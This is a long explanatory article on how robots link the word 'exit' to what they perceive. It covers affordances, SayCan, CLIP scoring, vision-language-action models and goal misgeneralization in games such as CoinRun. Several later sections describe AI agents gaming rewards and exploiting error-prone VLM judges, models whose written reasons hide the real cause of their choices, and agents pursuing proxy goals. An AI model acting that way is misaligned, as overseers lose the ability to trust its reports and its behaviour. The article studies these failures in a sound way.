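Suppose a cabinet has narrowed the way out of the second-floor office to 60 cm. The robot, which has wheels and is 45 cm wide, fits through. A colleague with 50 cm shoulders has to turn sideways, and a visitor in a 65 cm wheelchair can't get through. The stairway behind the lit sign is an exit under the US workplace rules and for most people on that floor, but not for the robot or the visitor. For a goal of this kind, the speaker's verdict therefore depends on the body $b$ that has to get out, and can be written $S(x,b)$.

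Instructions rarely specify $b$. When the robot is sent back to its charger, $b$ is the robot. When it leads a person outside, the route has to suit both of them, but when it only points the way, the route has to suit only the person. Gibson thought that children begin with what things afford their own bodies and have to learn what they afford other people. A robot that has learned only from its own successes and collisions has learned the easier part, what things afford its own body, but not what they afford people.

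Some readings of "exit" involve more than an affordance. Şahin and colleagues observe that someone who wants to sit down can look for anything that affords sitting, but finding their own chair requires recognizing it. Similarly, if "exit" means the door the robot came in by, the robot has to remember which door it used, because several others may let it through equally well.

### Can people see what a thing allows?

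Critics objected mainly to the claim that people perceive affordances directly, without inference or memory, and less to the role of the body. In *How direct is visual perception?*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981) argued that this claim explains nothing unless there is some limit on the properties that people can pick up. Without such a limit, one could say that people recognize shoes by picking up the property of being a shoe, or that the art historian Bernard Berenson recognized genuine Leonardos by picking up the property of having been painted by Leonardo.

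A natural limit would be to allow only properties that laws of nature connect with the light reaching the eye. A surface's texture would then qualify, but edibility apparently would not, since no pattern of light is produced by all edible things. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that people infer that something is edible from its colour, shape and smell, using generalizations from past experience. These generalizations can fail, which also explains mistakes. Gibson discussed mistakes, such as walking into a closed glass door because it looks like air, and noted that a little dirt on the glass would have prevented the accident. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that perception can hardly work by one kind of mechanism when it is right and another when it is wrong.

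Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace replied in the same year. They restricted "perception" to what guides action, so their theory did not have to explain how someone recognizes a shoe as a shoe. Their main example was the marsh periwinkle, a snail that climbs the nearest plant stem when the tide comes in. Other snails block its way just as stems do, but are no use for climbing. Turvey and his colleagues guessed that the periwinkle responds to any upright, opaque surface that is tall enough and takes up a certain angle of its view. One law would connect a pattern of light with such surfaces, and another would connect such surfaces with climbing, at least for this snail in this habitat. Together, the laws would let the light specify that something is climbable, so the snail would not need to infer it.

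This makes direct perception a claim biologists can test, but the claim depends on the habitat. If someone put a greased rod in the marsh, the snail would presumably head for that too. The second law holds where periwinkles live, much as a lit sign reliably marks the exit in a shop with one door. For a robot, it may not matter much whether perception is an inference from past cases or a direct response to a pattern, because both will go wrong when the pattern appears without the affordance.

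The readings of "exit" also differ in how much anyone could see directly. Whether a gap is wide enough may be visible at a glance. Whether a closed door leads outdoors usually isn't, and neither is whether a stairway legally counts as an exit, since that depends on its fire rating and a set of rules. Even if Gibson is right about gaps, a robot looking for a door to the outside or a legal exit needs signs, a map or past experience.

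### Uses that people overlook

In 1988 Donald Norman popularized the word "affordance" among designers, but he focused on the actions that users perceive as possible. A flat plate on a door suggests pushing and a handle suggests pulling, so a handle on a door that must be pushed misleads people. For Gibson, a door hidden in wood panelling affords leaving even if nobody notices it, but for a designer, an unnoticed door is no more useful than a wall. Norman later called a visible cue to a possible action a "signifier". An exit sign is a signifier because it shows people where they can leave but doesn't itself let them out. A robot that has learned to look for the sign has learned the signifier rather than the affordance.

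Knowing what an object is normally for can hide its other uses. The psychologist Karl Duncker asked people to mount small candles on a door at eye level, using objects that included tacks and small boxes. The solution was to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. All seven people given empty boxes solved the problem, but only three of the seven whose boxes held candles, tacks or matches did. Duncker called the effect functional fixedness, and Adamson confirmed it in 1952 with larger groups.

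This is a problem for the view that people perceive uses without classifying objects, because the boxes were in plain sight and could have served as shelves. Gibson could reply that people failed to notice this affordance, but then what they notice depends partly on what they take the object to be. A robot that first labels everything in a room and then looks up the usual use of each label would have the same limitation. It would overlook the window if the only uses listed for windows were light and air.

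Ignoring usual uses would not work either, because almost everything affords many actions. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some researchers therefore distinguish affordances from "invitations", the few currently relevant actions that an agent notices as possible. The window always affords leaving, but a visitor who asked for the exit on an ordinary afternoon would be surprised if the robot stopped in front of the window.

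### Versions for robots

Theorists still disagree about what an affordance is. In a 1977 definition quoted by Şahin and colleagues, Gibson described it as a combination of a thing's properties, taken with reference to an animal. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some theorists, like Turvey, regard affordances as dispositions of objects, while others regard them as relations between animals and features of the environment. On the dispositional view, a stem is climbable even when no snail is around, just as salt is soluble even when it is dry. Anthony Chemero, who defended the relational view in 2003, objected that dispositions never fail in the right conditions, whereas someone who is able to walk still trips occasionally. Robots also often fail at things they are able to do, so engineers have reason to sympathize with his objection.

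Şahin and colleagues propose a definition that a robot can use. An affordance is a relation that an agent has acquired, with the form

$$(\text{effect},\ (\text{entity},\ \text{behaviour})),$$

meaning that applying the behaviour to the entity produces the effect. After driving out through the glass door, the office robot could store (outside, (glass door, drive forward)). If the same behaviour later has the same effect at other doors, the robot can replace "glass door" with whatever those doors have in common. It thereby forms a category from what happened, without anyone naming it. This departs from Gibson, for whom the affordance was there before the robot tried anything. It also means that the category is only as good as the robot's trials.

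In *The learning and use of traversability affordance using range images* (2007), Uğur, Doğar and colleagues had a mobile robot with a 3D laser scanner learn where it could drive in a room full of spheres, cylinders and boxes. The robot learned to avoid boxes and upright cylinders but to drive into spheres, which rolled out of its way. It drove into a cylinder lying on its side only if the cylinder would roll away. The label "cylinder" would not have been enough to decide this, which supports Gibson's point about classification, at least for simple shapes and a single action.

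### Multiplying usefulness by feasibility

The best-known use of affordances with language is SayCan, a system that researchers at Google published in 2022. A language model can suggest sensible steps for a request, but it does not know what a particular robot can do in a particular room. The researchers therefore gave the robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge", and scored every skill $k$ by multiplying two estimates:

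$$\text{score}(k)=p(k\text{ helps}\mid\text{instruction})\times p(k\text{ succeeds}\mid\text{current state}).$$

The language model produced the left-hand estimate by calculating how probable the skill's description was as a continuation of the instruction. The other estimate came from reinforcement learning. If a robot receives a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 otherwise, its expected reward equals its chance of success, and a network can learn to predict this from camera images. The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, added its description to the text and scored the whole list again, until the highest-scoring option was to stop.

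Suppose the robot has two relevant skills and someone says "find the exit". With invented numbers, the scores for a wheeled robot and a robot dog might be:

| Skill | Helps | Succeeds (wheels) | Score (wheels) | Succeeds (legs) | Score (legs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go down the stairway | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Go out through the glass door | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The wheeled robot chooses the glass door and the robot dog chooses the stairs, so each avoids attempting something it would probably fail at. If the speaker wants the robot to return to its charger in the lobby by the way it came in, the wheeled robot is right, and the dog takes the wrong route without difficulty. If the speaker smells smoke and plans to follow the robot, the dog is right, because the wheeled robot would lead them to a lift. Each robot's scores are the same in both cases because the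 words are the same. The success estimate measures only whether this robot would complete the skill as described, so further practice on the stairs would raise the dog's score for them even when the speaker meant the glass door. The formula also includes nothing about the body of the person who is following.

The system's results are consistent with this division of labour. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, it chose a suitable sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. Without the success estimate, it chose a suitable sequence 67% of the time, so checking feasibility helped. But the researchers attributed 65% of the remaining planning errors to the language model and 35% to the success estimates.

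SayCan's language model received no images of the room, and the robot could only do what was on its list. Google's PaLM-E (2023) fed camera images into the language model itself, and RT-2 (2023), an early VLA, removed the need for a list. Several later systems, including Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, both from 2025, first generate a short subtask in words and then the movements for it. These robots can attempt far more than SayCan could, but they generally don't choose an action by multiplying separate estimates of usefulness and success. If one of them passes the stairway and goes to the lift, an observer can't look up whether it rated the stairs too difficult or didn't recognize them as the exit. Finding out requires further trials, like moving the bowl of apples.

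## How does a robot turn a word into a target?

A robot told to find the exit has to link the word "exit" to what its camera shows, which roboticists call grounding. Engineers do this in roughly three ways. Some robots have a detector that looks for the named thing and a separate planner that drives to it. Others have one trained network that turns the word and the images directly into wheel or arm movements. Most recently, researchers have given general-purpose AI models a camera and a few movement commands. The concept of an exit is held in a different place in each design, which affects whether anyone can check it before the robot sets off.

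### Scoring pictures against words

Many robots rely on a method that OpenAI popularized in 2021 with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million internet images and their captions. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, $u$, and a text encoder turns a phrase into a list of the same length, $v$. The match between them is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space:

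$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Training adjusted both of CLIP's encoders so that each image scored higher with its own caption than with the captions of other images. This fixes only the order of the scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) treats 0.24 as the start of a good match between a video frame and the speech heard at the time, although the scale goes up to 1. The scores were still informative, because people were better at pairing frames with utterances when the pair had a high CLIP score.

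Suppose the robot in the second-floor office compares "exit" with four parts of its camera image, and the speaker wants it to leave by the glass door. The scores in this table are invented:

| Part of the image | Similarity to "exit" | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit sign | 0.32 | accept | accept | accept |
| Glass door | 0.27 | reject | accept | accept |
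| Photograph of a door | 0.26 | reject | accept | accept |
| Cupboard door | 0.22 | reject | reject | accept |

With a threshold of 0.30, the robot misses the glass door and accepts the sign, which is a false alarm. At 0.25 it finds the glass door but also accepts the photograph, and at 0.20 it accepts the cupboard too. A threshold of 0.35 would remove every false alarm, but the robot would find nothing.

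The same trade-off applies to any set of scores. Let $M(t)$ be the share of real exits that score below the threshold $t$, and $F(t)$ the share of other things that score at least $t$. Raising $t$ can only turn acceptances into rejections, so $M$ never falls and $F$ never rises. Both can be zero only if every real exit scores higher than everything else. Here the sign scores higher than the glass door, so no threshold makes both zero. A robot that chose the highest-scoring match without a threshold would go to the sign. That would do no harm in a shop with one door, but in this office it would take the robot to the stairway.

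### A detector and a map

*VLFM* (Yokoyama, Ha and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that uses such scores to search an unfamiliar building. The robot turns once on the spot, then maps the obstacles around it with a depth camera. Every boundary between explored and unexplored floor is a possible place to go next. To choose among them, the robot scores each camera image against a sentence like "Seems like there is a bed ahead," using BLIP-2, a model that builds on CLIP. It writes the score onto the part of the map that the image covers.

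If the robot sees a place again, it averages the two scores, with more weight for the view that had the place nearer the middle of the image:

$$v_{\text{new}}=\frac{c_1v_1+c_2v_2}{c_1+c_2}$$

In a made-up example, a corridor that scores 0.30 at the edge of one image (weight 0.2) and 0.20 near the middle of another (weight 0.8) gets a weighted average of 0.22. The robot heads for the boundary with the highest value and repeats the process.

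A separate detector decides whether the robot has found the target. For common categories such as beds, the detector is a network with a fixed list of labels, and for everything else it is a network that accepts any phrase. Once the detector draws a box around something, the robot calculates the nearest point on it, drives there and stops.

BLIP-2 and the detector therefore each have their own concept of an exit, and the two can differ. BLIP-2 may give a corridor a high score because corridors often lead to exits, while the detector accepts only things that look like doors. An engineer can inspect both. If the robot stops at the photograph and the detector's box is around the photograph, the robot recognized the wrong thing but drove to it correctly. The box does not show why the photograph scored so well.

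The map in this system keeps only the scores for the current target. *MLFM* (2025) compares it with VLMaps, an alternative that stores the image features themselves. An engineer could query that map afterwards with "stairway" or "glass door" and see how close their scores came to the target's.

*OVSegDT* (Zemskova, Staroverov and colleagues, 2025) keeps a detector whose output people can inspect, but replaces the map and planner with a trained policy. This separate model outlines the target in each camera image, and the policy receives the outline along with the whole image and the word. The outline therefore no longer determines where the robot goes. The policy could, for instance, have learned to follow the green glow of a sign outside the outline.

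### Deciding whether there is an exit at all

The best match in a room may still be a bad one, so a detector also has to judge whether the thing is there. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, present a model from Meta that outlines everything in an image that fits a short noun phrase. It makes this judgement separately, by multiplying two estimates for each candidate $q$:

$$\text{score}(q)=p(\text{concept is present})\times p(q\text{ matches}\mid\text{concept is present})$$

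The presence estimate uses the whole image, while the match estimate concerns one region. Suppose a cupboard door looks quite like an exit, with a match of 0.8, but nothing else in the room suggests an exit, so the presence estimate is 0.3. Multiplying the two gives 0.24, which is below the cut-off of 0.5 that Carion and colleagues use in their evaluation.

When asked whether the thing named by a phrase was present, SAM 3 scored 0.82 and people scored 0.94 on a correlation measure where 1 means perfect answers and 0 means guessing. If half the phrases named something present, and misses and false alarms were equally common, these scores would correspond to error rates of 9% and 3%. The real test was less evenly balanced, so these error rates are only rough estimates.

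Much of the ability came from training on phrases that described things absent from the image. In shorter training runs, the correlation was 0.44 without these phrases and 0.68 with 30 per image, chosen to be plausible but wrong. For exits, this would mean labelling many cupboard doors and photographs as "not an exit", much as the US workplace rules require for real doors.

People can disagree about what a phrase covers, such as whether a "mirror" includes its frame. Carion and colleagues therefore had three experts label each phrase in part of the test, and the scoring allowed for more than one valid interpretation. A user can also correct the model by drawing a box around something it missed or wrongly included. Three such corrections raised its overall score by 21.6 points out of 100, because the model applied each one to similar objects elsewhere in the image. Drawing boxes is a practical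 way to show a robot which meaning of "exit" someone has in mind, provided that the meaning corresponds to something visible.

### From words straight to movements

Other robots have no detector to look at. *ABot-N0* (2026), a technical report from the AMAP CV Lab, describes a navigation model built on a language model with about four billion parameters. The words of the goal go into the language model together with current and past camera images. A second network then produces five waypoints, each with a position and a heading:

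$$W=\{(x_1,y_1,\theta_1),\dots,(x_5,y_5,\theta_5)\}$$

The training data included 16.9 million expert routes. Experts sometimes pass the same obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, so a network that learned the average route would drive into it. The waypoint network instead learns the range of routes and picks one. Similarly, if half the demonstrators had left by the glass door and half by the stairway, the network could learn to use both exits without learning when people mean one and when they mean the other.

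The concept of an exit is now spread over the network's weights, and an observer sees only waypoints. The model can answer questions such as where a certain café is, because its training included 5 million reasoning examples. But it answers questions and plans movements in separate branches, and a navigation request activates only the planning branch. If the model correctly says where the exit is, that is evidence that the shared network has the concept, but the robot may still drive somewhere else.

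A VLA for an arm works similarly. RT-2 represented each movement as a short string of whole numbers specifying how to move and rotate the hand and how to set the gripper, and it generated these numbers as if they were words. Newer systems, such as Physical Intelligence's π0, attach a second network that generates a smooth sequence of movements. If someone asks for a cup and the arm reaches for a bowl, an observer has no box or score to check. The observer can vary the scene and the wording, or train a simple classifier on the network's internal activity to see whether it distinguishes cups from bowls. Even if the activity does distinguish them, the part that moves the arm may not use the distinction.

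### What robot training can erase

Developers turn a VLM into a VLA by training it on robot data, which covers far fewer concepts than the VLM's original training data. This training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce an error $L_{\text{action}}(\theta)$, which measures only how far the robot's movements are from the demonstrator's. If no demonstration involves a turnstile, a change to the weights that slightly improves the movements will reduce the error even if it ruins the network's concept of a turnstile.

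*From Intention to Execution* (2025), by Irving Fang and colleagues, tested several VLAs for this loss on 50 simulated tasks that varied the objects, the wording and what the robot saw. In unfamiliar scenes, the robots often moved towards the right object but then failed to handle it, so those failures were mostly due to a lack of skill. But the paper also found that training on actions can weaken the original VLM's reasoning abilities.

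One remedy is to keep practising the old material. Developers mix questions about ordinary images into the robot training and minimize a combined error,

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{action}}(\theta)+\lambda L_{\text{image-text}}(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the old material counts. The developers of RT-2 did this, and found that the robot generalized better than with robot data alone.

Danny Driess and colleagues at Physical Intelligence proposed another remedy, knowledge insulation, in 2025. The movement network that developers attach to a VLM starts with random weights. In ordinary training, corrections for its early mistakes also alter the VLM. Driess and colleagues found that this slowed training and impaired the transfer of knowledge, so they blocked these corrections from reaching the VLM. The VLM still learned about movement from a word-like code for actions, and it continued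 to train on images and text.

Zemskova and colleagues avoid the problem by never changing their image and text encoders, but this means the encoders also cannot learn from the robot's experience. None of these methods ensures that a robot uses the knowledge it has kept, and robot arms sometimes carry out a familiar routine regardless of the instruction.

### A general model with a camera and four moves

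*Embodied Agents Take Control* used general models, such as versions of Claude and GPT, without giving them any robot training. Each model could call two tools. One returned a single camera image, and the other carried out a short list of moves (forward, left, right or stop). The model received no map and no signal when it hit something, so it had to request another image to see what its moves had done. In one logged episode, the model took 20 images and made 111 moves.

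These agents now navigate better than many specially trained systems, and their written reasoning makes the concept easier to examine. For example, an agent may write that the stairway under the sign must be the exit. In some failed episodes, the researchers could tell that the agent had misinterpreted the instruction and then acted on that misinterpretation.

But the reasons a model writes down are not always the real ones. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, without mentioning the pattern in their explanations. A robot could likewise write that it is looking for a way outside while its choices follow lit signs, so moving the sign and watching where the robot goes is still a better test than reading its log.

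A general model can also have the right concept of an exit but get its location wrong. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), Gemini 4 correctly answered 98% of the questions sampled from one spatial reasoning test and 53.9% of those from another. The samples had only 20 and 23 questions, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

*ImagineNav++* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) requires less geometric reasoning from the VLM. One network generates pictures of what the robot would see from six places it could go, an unmodified VLM picks the most promising picture, and a separate policy drives the robot there. The VLM also gives a short reason, for instance that an image "may contain chair and has not been explored". These reasons make each choice easy to review, but the chair may exist only in the generated picture.

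### Do models agree with people about good examples?

All these robots get most of their word meanings from models trained on internet data, and at a coarse level such models match human concepts well. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes a study by Du and colleagues, who analysed 4.7 million judgements, by people and by two models, about which of several objects was the odd one out. Across the 1,854 objects studied, the models' pattern of similarities was close to the human one.

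Models also tend to choose the same words as people. People usually call a dog a "dog" rather than an "animal" or the name of its breed, and psychologists call this middle level of description the basic level. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) asked two small open VLMs to describe 28,250 pictures in as few words as possible. One model used the basic-level word in 60% of its answers and the other in 52%. Sawyer and colleagues consider this consistent with human behaviour, but they compared the models with a rough minimum of 50% rather than with people describing the same pictures.

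Language models agree less with people about how typical an item is of its category. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) compared Rosch's typicality ratings with the probability that language models gave to sentences such as "A robin is a bird", and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.41. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 models against the ratings of Rosch and of McCloskey and Glucksberg. The models grouped items into categories much as people do, but the similarity between an item's vector and its category's vector correlated only weakly with typicality, at 0.38 for one older model and below 0.15 for most newer models that generate text.

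These low figures may partly reflect the method. A model's internal vector for "penguin" is different from the answer it would give if asked how typical a bird a penguin is, and Shani and colleagues could not examine closed models such as GPT-5. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) used the probabilities of phrases instead of vectors, and still found that models were less reliable at picking the more typical of two kinds of an object, such as a tumbler and a shot glass, when people could name many kinds of that object.

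The same decline appears with images. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), models' similarity ratings for pictures of rocks agreed well with people's when averaged over categories, but only modestly for single pairs, most of which had one or two human ratings. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), similarity scores agreed with people's comparative judgements on 58.5% to 63.5% of comparisons between images, but on only 51.5% to 56.1% of comparisons between an image and a text, the kind a robot makes when it looks for an exit.

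Typicality matters when three things on the table could be called cups, because a speaker who says only "a cup" probably expects the most ordinary one. A robot may not need typicality if any cup will do.

### Unusual instances

People and models differ more on strange objects. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed five VLMs a picture of an object with a made-up name, then an altered version, and asked whether the name could apply to both. They also collected 2,400 judgements from people on the same kind of question. Changes of shape mattered more than changes of texture for both, but the models kept applying the name to altered objects that people rejected. Models also struggled with new names for familiar things, such as "blomwich" for a chair, and tended to go back to the usual word. That could be a problem in an office where people call the goods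 lift "the exit". The models in this study were fairly small or dated from 2025 and earlier.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including some from 2026, on pairs of pictures that differed in one detail, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. The models counted correctly 91.6% of the time on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the normal number, which suggests that they recognized the animal and answered from memory. Warning the models that some pictures had been altered raised their accuracy on those pictures only to 53.8%.

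The models wrongly gave the normal number more often when parts had been removed (64% to 67% of the time) than when parts had been added (22% to 36%). A robot with the same weakness might fail to detect that a door has no handle or that a staircase lacks its bottom steps. This is a guess, since counting ears is different from judging doors, and most of the tests did not allow the models to reason before answering. Four models that could reason first improved by an average of 3.8 points.

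### A judge that the robot learns to please

Engineers also use VLMs to train robots. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and in a simulator the designer can compute one from facts that the program already has. Zemskova and colleagues give their agent 2.5 points for reaching the target and a smaller reward at each step:

$$R_t=0.5\,\big(\text{clip}(d_{t-1}-d_t)+\text{clip}(b_t-b_{t-1})\big)$$

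Here $d_t$ is the distance to the target in metres, $b_t$ is the number of pixels the target really occupies in the image, and clip limits each difference to between −1 and 1.

Taken literally, even this formula has a loophole. An agent that walks eight steps towards a visible target gains about 4 points for pixels, because any growth of one pixel or more counts as 1. It can then turn away, walk back and turn round again. Walking back cancels the points for distance, but the agent keeps most of the points for pixels because the target is out of view. One such loop could earn more than the 2.5 points for finishing.

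In a real office nobody has a pixel-perfect record of where the exits are, so a VLM can act as the judge. Rocamonde and colleagues (2023) used CLIP's similarity score directly as the reward,

$$R(s)=\cos\big(\text{image}(s),\text{text}(\text{goal})\big),$$

where $s$ is the current situation and "image" and "text" are the two encoders. With a single sentence for each goal, they trained a simulated humanoid to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. It saves the designer from having to write a formula for kneeling.

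A robot in training looks for whatever scores highest, and some of the highest scores are mistakes. With the invented scores for the office, it would learn to go and look at the lit sign. This can happen even if the judge makes only occasional errors. Suppose it wrongly accepts 2% of the places that are not exits, and its errors are independent. A robot that tries 50 such places has a $1-0.98^{50}\approx 64\%$ chance of finding at least one that the judge accepts, and training then teaches it to return there. A judge that is right about 98% of randomly chosen places can therefore be wrong about most of the places where the robot ends up.

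Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in language models in 2022. They trained models to please one automatic judge, and checked the results with a better judge that stood in for people. If $d$ measures how far training has moved the model from where it started, the better judge's score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

with positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This rises at first and then falls, while the score from the judge in training continues to rise.

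VLMs may be especially easy to exploit because they tend to answer "yes". In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), researchers showed five VLMs pictures of animals and asked, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" All five were right about every normal animal, but they averaged only 25% on altered ones, such as a puma with five legs. A judge like this rewards things that look roughly right, so a robot in training has no reason to do more. Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, and two models trained on similar internet images may both accept the photograph of the door.

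## How can a capable agent learn the wrong concept?

An agent can learn the wrong concept even when its reward is always correct, not only when the reward is faulty, as when a judge accepts a photograph of a door. Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations of this in 2021 and 2022, using simple video games. The agent sees only the pixels on the screen, and a program keeps generating new levels, so memorizing a sequence of moves does not help.

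### The coin and the cheese

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin, which is the only way to score. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent dodged the enemies as well as before, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

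The agent might have been aiming for the wall or just running to the right. To find out, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times that it got there, so it was running to the right. The training method also produces a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come and helps to train the policy. The critic's predictions peaked just in front of the wall, and did not discernibly change when a coin was in view. Instead of learning to value the coin, the two networks had each learned a different proxy for it. An engineer who inspected the critic to find out where the agent was heading would have wrongly concluded that it was heading for the wall.

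Even an agent that ignores coins will bump into some of them. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Their agent missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so seeing the coin had some effect on its behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment with a different training method and found almost no effect, since its agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

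Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin far more often when coins were placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and more variety helped further. In the repeat experiment, the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and the agent also found coins in the other four fifths. Presumably the variety helped because running to the end no longer always led to the coin.

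Agents needed more variety in training to improve in a second game, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when the researchers moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner. Larger regions gave better results, but the agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was often elsewhere during training.

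### Means that become goals

In another maze task, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

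*Goal Misgeneralization* describes a more harmful case, in a three-dimensional world with obstacles. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It gained reward for going to the correct next sphere and lost reward for going to a wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, so it learned to follow it and to remember the route for when the partner disappeared. It never received a reward for the act of following.

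The researchers then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner from one wrong sphere to the next, losing reward each time, and scored far lower than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem, but following the partner had never been a mistake in training. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, and the agent lost much less reward. Similarly, a robot that had learned to leave buildings by following people might work well at five o'clock, when people are going home, but follow them to the kitchen at noon.

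### Why a correct reward does not settle the goal

Robert Miles explained the cause in a 2021 video that MIT's *Week 3*, a course page on AI safety, lists as a core reading. His example is the maze with the green exit signs and, later, the green apples. Before the apples appear, an agent that heads for the exit and an agent that heads for anything green earn exactly the same. If $D$ stands for everything that happened in training, Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two goals:

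$$\frac{P(\text{green}\mid D)}{P(\text{exit}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{green})}{P(D\mid\text{exit})}\times\frac{P(\text{green})}{P(\text{exit})}$$

Both goals lead to the same behaviour in every training maze, so the first ratio on the right is 1, however many such mazes there are. Training therefore does not change the odds, which still reflect how readily this learner adopts each goal without any evidence. Neural networks do not calculate these odds, but *Goal Misgeneralization* gives a similar explanation. Several networks can fit the training data equally well, and which one training produces depends on the model's biases and on chance factors such as its random starting weights.

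An agent can also learn the wrong concept without a neural network. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical assistant that books flights for a user, Alice, who dislikes stops, night flights and high prices. The assistant has seen her choose two flights, both non-stop and at night, and it looks for three weights that explain these choices. Alice's real weights of −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights explain them. Weights of 1 for cost, −5 for stops and 2 for night flights explain them equally well, but an assistant that learns these weights will book expensive night flights.

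Langosco and colleagues expect a learner to favour proxies that are easier to detect than the intended goal, or that it encounters more often. An agent can detect green from a few pixels, but it has to know something about buildings to recognize an exit. In the maze with chests, the agent came across keys more often than it opened chests.

### Which features win

One experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests that these agents favour colour over shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way.

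In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that the comparison was not quite fair, because the program shrank each image before the agent saw it, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew both objects so that they always stayed visible, and used smaller mazes. Training an agent now took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

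The researchers began with 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most of these agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, probably because of its color rather than its shape. A screen makes yellow by mixing red and green light, and the agent receives the red, green and blue parts of the image separately. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the green part, where a green line looks much like the yellow line it was trained to find.

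Other tests supported this explanation. Agents that preferred green lines to red ones also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. Chance determined which part of the image an agent relied on. So two robots could finish the same training with the same perfect score and still go to different places in a new building, and testing one would reveal little about the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so an engineer who tested a dozen would probably have missed it.

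These results also show that an agent can learn a wrong concept that a person wouldn't think of. Someone guessing what a robot might take "exit" to mean could list signs, doors and green things, but probably not "bright in the second of three number grids".

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then had them choose between two objects in each of 276 test environments. Shape generally mattered more than colour, crosses attracted agents most, and black had the least influence. Brown and Young used a single random seed for each agent, and their objects and network differed from those of Langosco and colleagues. Together, the two studies suggest that agents have strong biases, but not that the same feature matters most in every setting.

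### Training in stages

Brown and Young also trained many of their agents in two stages, first on one object and then on another. Features that an agent had learned to value in the first stage often still attracted it after the second, even if the second object did not have them. To predict such effects, they treated the value of an object as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the goal's value $v$ until it reaches a ceiling $V$, and the goal's features share the increase according to how salient they are. Leaving out the tendency of agents to confuse similar features, the change in the value $u_k$ of a feature with salience $s_k$ is

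$$\Delta u_k=\frac{s_k^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}\,(V-v),$$

where the sum covers all the features of the current goal.

Suppose signs have a salience of 2, ways outside have a salience of 1, and the ceiling is 5. If every training exit has both features, the sign gets four fifths of the value. The last column below gives the chance that the robot chooses an unsigned door to the outside over a sign that leads nowhere, which is $1/(1+e^{-(u_{\text{outside}}-u_{\text{sign}})})$.

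| Training | Value of a sign | Value of a way outside | Chooses the way outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed exits only | 4 | 1 | 5% |
| Signed exits, then unsigned exits | 4 | 5 | 73% |
| Unsigned exits, then signed exits | 0 | 5 | 99% |

In the second row, the robot learns to value ways outside but never has a reason to stop valuing signs. In the third, it already values ways outside as highly as it can by the time signs appear, so training adds no further value for signs to share. These values are like the feature weights people use to judge a new case, except that they come from the network and the order of its training.

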